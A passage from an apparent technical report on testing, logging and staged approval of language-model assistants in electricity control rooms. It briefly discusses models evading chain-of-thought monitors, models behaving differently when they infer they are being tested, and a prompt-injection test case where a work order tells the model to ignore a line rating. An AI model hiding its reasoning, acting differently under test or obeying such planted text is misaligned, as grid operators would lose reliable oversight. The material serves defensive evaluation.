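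The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) found that models had a harder time hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written steps. The reasoning behind a complicated redispatch plan may therefore be better evidence than that behind a one-line diagnosis. Investigators can use the reasoning to decide what to examine, then compare it with the tool calls and grid data. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which the log should label as a summary.

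### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a program again on its original inputs to see whether it produces the same result. A language model may give a different answer even when it always chooses the most probable token, because of small differences in arithmetic between runs.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then differ.

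In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

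A utility that runs its own model could reproduce an answer exactly by using this method and keeping the same model file, software, hardware and settings. With a hosted model, the utility may have no control over the calculations, in which case replay produces a range of answers instead of the original one. That range is still useful, though the utility can't obtain it if the supplier has retired the version. If the model omits an overload in 3 of 200 runs, the original omission was probably a rare error, whereas 180 omissions would point to a consistent weakness.

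Replaying an agent is harder because each tool result affects its next step. The replay should use the saved results, since live tools would return data about today's grid. If the agent makes a call it did not make the first time, there is no saved result, so the investigator has to run the tool on the saved snapshot.

A verifier's decision is much easier to reproduce, because the same version with the same settings applies the same equations and limits to the saved data. Rounding matters only when a result is almost exactly at a limit, as in the hot-weather example, where the flow and the limit are both 170 MW. The verifier's specification should therefore set a tolerance, and the log should include the calculated flow as well as the word "released". An investigator without the original language model can still establish whether the verifier should have released the model's proposal, given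 the data available at the time.

### Hash-chained logs

An investigator also has to know that nobody has changed the records. Rafy's prototype verifier uses a hash chain, built from the same kind of hash that identifies a model file. The method has three steps:

1. The program writes a record of each decision, with a hash of the grid state, the command, the result and the reason.
2. It calculates a new hash from that record and the hash of the previous one.
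3. At regular intervals, the utility sends the latest hash to an outside organisation, such as its regional entity.

In symbols, the second step is

$$
h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,r_t)
$$

where $r_t$ is the new record, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hash, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two together. If someone changes record 500 from "refused" to "released", its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The person could recalculate all of them, but the result would no longer match the hash held outside the utility. Rafy's program successfully checked a chain of 4,000 records, and in a separate test it detected an altered decision.

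A hash chain does not prove that a record was true when the program wrote it. If the verifier used a wrong line rating, the chain preserves that rating. It also cannot reveal a decision that never entered the log, so the utility should compare the number of released commands with the number that the control equipment received. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite everything since the last outside copy, or up to an hour of records if copies are hourly. If the log contains only a hash of the grid state, nobody can reconstruct the state from the log after the snapshot is gone.

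### Confidentiality and storage

A complete decision record would help an attacker because it would contain the grid's layout, its weakest points and the limits the verifier applies. It might also include companies' commercial data and show how quickly named operators worked. The utility could encrypt the records, replace operators' names with codes and require two people to approve access to the full version.

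If managers use the timing data to discipline staff, operators may wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve", which would make the data worthless. A promise like ENTSO-E's, to use the data only for investigation, would protect staff and keep the data useful.

A utility should arrange access to the model supplier's evidence before it needs any. Its contract could require the supplier to preserve logs and the model version on request, and to release them to an investigator under agreed protections. If the privacy terms require the supplier to delete every prompt immediately, which is sensible for security, the utility's own copy will be the only one. The utility's gateway server should therefore save each prompt and answer before the supplier deletes them.

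New European rules may not help much with access. According to the Florence School of Regulation, the European Commission proposed a framework for sharing grid data in July 2026, but it would be voluntary and meant for research and innovation. In North America, ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) reports that NERC and the regional entities have proposed retiring a 2019 guide on protected grid information because newer standards have overtaken it. A utility that based its storage rules on that guide should check them against CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3.

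Storage space is a minor problem by comparison. If a compressed grid snapshot takes 20 megabytes and the utility saves one every five minutes, three years of snapshots take about 6.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Three years would match both the usual audit cycle and the retention period for cybersecurity evidence. The utility should keep voice recordings of instructions that the model helped draft for as long as the rest of the record, since an investigator needs them to check what plant operators heard.

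The records also have to survive the event they describe. S&P Global reported that Spain's final data for 28 and 29 April were delayed because measuring equipment failed when the power went out. The logging system should have backup power and copy its records to a second site through an account that neither the model nor the verifier can use to delete them.

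## Testing and staged introduction

Decision records help investigators after an accident, but they can also be used to test an assistant before it has any influence. A system operator can run the assistant on live data, record what it would have advised and score the results. Control rooms already introduce conventional software in much the same way.

### How control rooms change software now

Testing of a new energy management system (EMS) usually begins with a factory acceptance test at the supplier's premises. The system operator's staff work through agreed scripts, for example by tripping a line in a simulated grid and checking that the right alarm appears. A site acceptance test then repeats much of this on the system operator's computers with real communication links, because a program that passed at the factory can still read the wrong meter.

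Control-room operators practise on a training simulator, which has the same screens as the EMS but a simulated grid behind them. During shadow running, the new system receives live data and staff record its output without using it. In parallel operation, staff can consult both systems, but only one sends commands. The new system takes over at cutover, and a rollback returns control to the old one if something goes wrong.

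Ontario's system operator, IESO, went through the last of these steps in 2025, when it replaced its dispatch software and opened a new day-ahead market. Tomczak (2024), in *Renewed Market Launch Plan Update*, described a plan to phase in processes, tools and rules over several months. IESO (2024) planned to start the real-time market at midnight and take the first day-ahead offers the following day. Starting both at once would have made it harder to return to the old system, because it was unclear how day-ahead trades would then be settled.

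Companies tested their connections from 17 to 28 March, and volunteers joined IESO's staff for a live rehearsal from 31 March to 2 April, according to IESO's *MRP Cutover Test Plan*. Under the timetable in IESO (2025), the old dispatch engines stopped at 22:40 and the new one became available between 22:50 and 23:30. In the real cutover, staff would send dispatch instructions by hand from the time the old engines stopped until the new one was available.

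Most of the problems that IESO (2025) reported afterwards involved data. Several critical resources had no dispatch data in the day-ahead market, so IESO reminded companies to submit offers. Some companies noticed that reports for the first hour were missing, but IESO had planned this so that its staff could validate the new engine's results before publishing any.

The rehearsal did not include either fallback, manual dispatch or rollback. IESO (2024) left companies to practise rollback later, on their own schedule. IESO's staff may have practised both separately. A control room that adopts a language model should rehearse working without it, with everyone who would be on shift.

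IESO's *MRP Readiness Plan for Market Renewal Launch* included criteria for deciding whether to launch and a rollback sequence. IESO scheduled that decision for 30 April, allowed until 7 May to complete the transition, and restricted registration changes for about a week on either side. The software supplier OATI reports that several of its customers moved to the new market starting on 1 May.

New York's system operator, NYISO, was replacing its EMS when new federal rules on line ratings required fundamental changes to the same key applications, and it asked for more time to comply (FERC, 2024). Installing a language model and a new EMS in the same month would create a similar overlap, and the operator would have trouble finding out which had caused a fault.

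A language model can go through all these steps, but shadow running reveals less about it than about a state estimator. If the assistant proposes moving 30 MW at 14:05 and nobody does so, the data at 14:10 don't reflect the move. Shadow running therefore can't show how a series of proposals would affect the grid. It also can't show whether control-room operators would catch the assistant's mistakes, because they are not yet relying on it. Testing either one requires the training simulator.

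### What system operators use and pilot

ERCOT has described two machine-learning forecasting tools that it was using in August 2025. One forecasts the energy stored in batteries, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Each forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. The tools provide information to staff and do not control equipment.

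ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the faulty dispatch inputs that cause most abnormal prices. ERCOT's existing checks could miss some problems for more than six months. Early results suggested that the new tool found causes faster, but ERCOT gave no error rate.

Language models appear in the white paper only as a potential use. The suggestions range from finding an operating guideline to recommending load shedding (disconnecting customers in an emergency), and they need very different amounts of evidence. ERCOT also notes that few of its staff are prepared to develop machine-learning tools and that cybersecurity standards limit its use of cloud services.

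In July 2025, California's system operator, CAISO, planned to pilot Genie, a generative AI product from OATI that analyses reports of equipment outages. This is a much smaller role than recommending a dispatch, but a missed outage could still leave the control room misinformed about the state of the grid.

The largest US effort is a proposed national AI platform for grid operators, described in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* (2026). It is part of the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science and energy, and is led by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, where the eGridGPT work took place. The laboratories plan to train the platform on grid control data, past disturbances and stress tests. Grid operators will then test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions.

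*Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid* (Coad, 2026) lists faster contingency analysis for storms that damage many parts of the grid at once as one aim of the research. The Department of Energy's target is to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, but faster calculations help dispatch only if they are also accurate. Larson (2026) reported in July, in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, that the programme also funds tools that support operators in real time. Brookhaven Lab leads a related project on grid models whose partners include NYISO and Con Edison, so at least some of the work will involve organisations that run real networks.

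University prototypes give a better idea of what a language model can do, but their tests are small. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues built an assistant that runs entirely on local computers. It selects a script, runs it in a power-grid simulator and explains the output. On a synthetic 40-bus model of Hawaii's grid, it correctly reported 27.60 MW at one bus and found no voltage violations.

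A fine-tuned version scored 0.7735 on a measure of how closely its answers resembled reference answers in meaning. Such a score is nearly useless for approving a control-room tool, because an answer with the earlier mix-up between "to 130 MW" and "by 130 MW" could easily score well.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit to find out what AI electric, gas and water utilities already use, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Utilities had 60 days to list every use and disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. They must also report twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026).

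Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* mentions uses such as customer service, outage prediction, equipment inspection, and analysis of drone data for managing trees near power lines, but does not mention dispatch. The order covers utilities, but NYISO runs the state's dispatch, so even a complete inventory may omit the control room, where a faulty assistant could do the most harm.

### How many clean trials are enough?

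Suppose a system operator shadow-runs an assistant for 500 decisions and finds no serious error. If each decision has the same independent probability $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

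The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded up. For 500 clean trials, the bound is about 0.6 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot show that.

A control room that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so a failure rate of 0.6 per cent would mean about 630 failures a year. Failing less than once in ten years would mean a failure rate below one in 1,051,200. To show that the assistant meets that standard, the system operator would need about 3.15 million trials without a failure, or 30 years of shadow running. A single failure during the trials would raise the requirement to about 47 years.

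Dividing 3 by the number of years of shadow running without a failure gives an approximate upper bound on the yearly failure rate. Three months without a failure show only that the rate is below about 12 a year, and a full year lowers that bound to 3. Making decisions more often adds little evidence, because the grid barely changes between 05:00 and 05:05. A quiet spring of decisions every five minutes provides about 26,000 trials, but hardly any evidence about how the system would perform in an ice storm.

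The trials also have to be scored, which can take many hours of staff time. A solver can check proposed dispatches automatically, but a person has to check the summaries for omissions. At two minutes each, three months of summaries would take 864 hours. Staff could score a random sample of summaries, plus those for every interval in which conventional software found an overload.

An absolute target of one failure in ten years is reasonable for an assistant that acts alone, but excessive for one that only explains alarms, since control-room operators make mistakes without it too. For an assistant that only explains alarms, a comparison is more useful. Two groups of operators could handle the same simulated emergencies, one with the assistant and one without, while trainers count missed overloads and bad instructions in each group. The scenarios should include wrong advice from the assistant,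 or the trial would leave out its main risk.

### Four ways to reduce the burden

In simulation, 100 copies of the assistant could complete 3.15 million trials in about 11 days if each trial takes 30 seconds. These trials can replace experience on the real grid only if the simulator produces each kind of situation about as often as the grid does and includes whatever would make the assistant fail. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, warns that simulated training data often leave out unusual cases that occur in practice. Simulated tests have the same weakness. For example, a simulator without the protection settings of Spanish power plants could run millions of cases without reproducing the 2025 blackout.

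Replaying old data is a useful compromise because the data includes real storms and faulty meters. Ten years of replay without a failure would lower the bound to 0.3 failures a year. This works only if the future resembles the past, which is doubtful on a grid that is quickly adding batteries and data centres. The supplier must also not have trained the model on the same events.

Testing on deliberately hard cases reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose only 1 per cent of intervals are difficult, because a line is near its limit or some data are missing, and the assistant never fails in the others. It would face about 10,500 difficult intervals in ten years, and about 31,500 trials on such cases without a failure would be enough. That is a hundredth of the number otherwise needed, but the reduction depends on knowing which cases are hard. Language models sometimes fail on problems that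 look easy to people, so the system operator still has to test ordinary intervals.

A separately tested verifier saves even more, because an unsafe action has to get past both programs. If $p$ is the rate of unsafe proposals and $q$ is the share of them that the verifier releases, the rate of unsafe actions is

$$
r=p\,q
$$

With 500 clean trials, $p$ is below about 0.6 per cent. To keep $r$ below one in 1,051,200, the verifier can then release at most about one in 6,300 unsafe proposals. To show this, it must block all of about 19,000 unsafe test proposals. The two tests together take under 20,000 trials instead of 3.15 million, but combining their 95 per cent bounds guarantees only 90 per cent confidence.

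In this calculation, $q$ must describe the verifier's performance under real conditions, because tests with perfect data would greatly underestimate it. TwinGridShield's verifier accepted 10.24 per cent of unsafe actions when line ratings were 5 per cent too high. With $p$ at 0.6 per cent, that rate would mean about 65 unsafe actions a year. The 19,000 test proposals should therefore include wrong ratings, old measurements and incorrect network records, in realistic proportions. The saving applies only to commands, so alarm summaries need their own evidence.

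### Why a model update reopens the question

Successful trials are evidence only about the model version tested. A new model may be better on average and still fail in a situation the old one handled well, and nobody can tell from the size of the update which answers will change. NERC's cybersecurity rules on configuration changes do not require anyone to check the quality of the new model's advice.

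Starting another 30 years of shadow running after each update is impossible. A repeat-test suite, a fixed set of cases that staff run on every version, can at least find many of the changes that matter. For a dispatch assistant, it might contain these:

| Kind of case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | Quiet night with no overload | Recommends no change |
| Hidden N-1 problem | 180 and 20 MW in the three-bus grid | Reports the overload after line 1–3 fails |
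| Old data | Breaker reading 40 minutes out of date | Reports the age and does not rely on the reading |
| Conflicting evidence | Silent alarms and a neighbour's call about a tripped line | Reports the conflict and names a measurement to check |
| Change of wording | "To 130 MW" and "by 130 MW" | Gives the right final output for each |
| Malicious text | Work order that tells the model to ignore a rating | Keeps the rating and flags the text |
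| Failed tool | Power-flow calculation does not converge | Reports that it has no result |
| Earlier mistake | Any serious error from shadow running | Does not repeat the error |

Each case needs many runs. Fifty runs of one case without a failure show only that the assistant fails it less than about 6 per cent of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 such runs, which is practical for the few cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

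Staff should compare versions case by case as well as by total score. Suppose the old model passes 990 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 992. The new model may pass all ten cases that the old one failed but fail eight that the old one passed, including one where it misses an overload during a storm. The system operator would then have good reason to reject the new model despite its higher score.

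If the supplier sees all the test cases, it may tune the model to pass them, so the system operator should keep some secret and replace them regularly. Recent models often infer that they are probably being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to the control room. After the test suite, the new version should run in shadow mode for some time while the old one remains in use.

A model update invalidates less of the evidence for the verifier. If the verifier hasn't changed, the 19,000 refusals still count, and staff can repeat the 500 trials of the model in less than two days of shadow running. They should also add the new model's unsafe proposals to the verifier's tests, in case the new model makes kinds of mistakes that the old one did not.

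Stewart and colleagues recommend retesting a model regularly, perhaps yearly, and after major changes to the grid. They also suggest that a utility could relax rule-based checks on the model's recommendations as it comes to trust the model. The second suggestion is poor advice for dispatch, because months of good results with one model are weak evidence that its replacement will work well, whereas evidence that the checks work still holds after the model is replaced.

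### Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-based method

Regulators should require more evidence for uses of AI whose failure could do more harm. Stewart and colleagues assess each use against nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, cost, loss of data, and how difficult the grid becomes to understand. They consider ten kinds of attack or failure, such as false input data and tampering with the model, and rate each use on a colour scale from green (lowest consequence) to red (highest).

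In their example, they rate predictive maintenance green and fault location orange. They rate autonomous grid control red because false measurements could make it disconnect parts of the grid. They stress that the rating depends on the installation. A tool that one utility consults occasionally could be much more dangerous at another that relies on it.

The method also separates three ways an AI system can fail its users: by being unavailable, inaccurate or slow. These lead to different tests. If an alarm assistant stops working while the original alarm list is still on the screen, operators lose little, so the assistant's accuracy matters most. A program that adjusts a battery automatically also needs tests of its response time and of what the battery does when the program stops.

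Unusually, Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequences of not using AI. They rate these as high for fault detection, where slow manual work can lengthen outages, and moderate for autonomous grid control. By their ratings, a utility risks more by adopting autonomous control badly than by waiting to adopt it.

Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* turns this approach into a self-assessment for grid operators. Its five steps cover the organisation's needs, possible uses, readiness, an implementation plan and safeguards. The user gets a risk score from 1 to 45 across nine consequence categories, then answers questions about matters such as manual override, monitoring, who may approve changes, and how staff test model updates.

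COGNITO is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it does not prescribe mandatory controls or set an acceptable failure rate. Stewart and colleagues give 99 per cent correct recommendations as an example of a criterion for moving to automatic control. With dispatch every five minutes, a 1 per cent error rate would mean about 1,050 wrong decisions a year, or nearly three a day.

A system operator could instead set a maximum failure rate for each colour. A green tool that searches procedures might need 300 trials without a failure, enough to show a rate below 1 per cent. An orange alarm assistant might need 3,000 failure-free trials on difficult cases, to show a rate below 0.1 per cent on such cases. A red tool with permission to act would have to meet the ten-year target, which in practice means relying on a verifier. These figures are a starting point for negotiation, but any numerical limit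 would be easier to audit than a requirement that a tool be "sufficiently reliable".

### Four stages of permission

Stewart and colleagues recommend some months of shadow running, then human approval of each recommendation, and finally automatic action for specific functions. For a language model, it makes sense to add a stage in which the assistant explains data but recommends nothing. A system operator could set these conditions:

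| Stage | Entry test | Stop condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Passes the repeat tests, has read-only access and keeps complete records | Tries to exceed its permissions, or its records have gaps | None needed, as nobody uses the output |
| Explain | Completes a summer and a winter in shadow running, and 3,000 difficult cases without missing an overload | Leaves out an overload that conventional software found, or changes version without notice | Original alarms and contingency results, always on display |
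| Recommend | Verifier passes its tests, and operators reject at least 95 per cent of wrong proposals in the simulator | Verifier releases an action that breaks a limit, or operators' rejection rate falls below 95 per cent | Existing optimiser and the operator's own plan |
| Act within limits | Engineers show that the grid can withstand every permitted action, and the whole system meets the ten-year target | Data are too old, the verifier fails, or a command goes outside the limits | Software withdraws the model's access and applies a safe fixed schedule |

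An assistant should be given permission for one function at a time. It might be allowed to recommend changes in generator output while it is still limited to explaining switching plans, because a switching error can be much harder to reverse. A system operator that expanded the assistant's permissions for every function at once would be approving the most dangerous task based on how the assistant did on the easiest.

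The stop conditions for the last stage have to work automatically, since an operator may need minutes to notice a problem. In the earlier stages, the person on shift should be able to switch the assistant off without asking a manager. Turning it back on should take longer and require someone to explain the failure. Otherwise, shift staff might restart it and treat a serious omission as a passing glitch, much as FirstEnergy's IT staff in 2003 treated the alarm server as repaired once they had restarted it.

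Operators also need to practice the fallbacks regularly. Once a month, a shift could work without the assistant for a few hours on a calm day, then do the same for a simulated bad day. The safe schedule for a battery needs testing too, because stopping the battery is not always safe. If the city in the earlier example depends on 10 MW from its battery to stay within the N-1 limit, a program that shuts the battery down after losing its data feed would push the city over that limit.

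Operators in neighbouring control rooms should know which stage an assistant has reached. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI assistance and others do not. For example, a system operator that starts redispatching every five minutes could surprise a neighbour that still plans by the hour, even if each change is safe on the first operator's own grid.

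After a model update, the assistant should return to shadow running for every function, then regain its permissions as it passes the tests again. This could take weeks, and suppliers may release new models several times a year. A system operator might therefore skip some updates, provided the supplier still fixes security faults in the older model. For the last stage, a small conventional controller would often be better, because its supplier has less reason to replace it.
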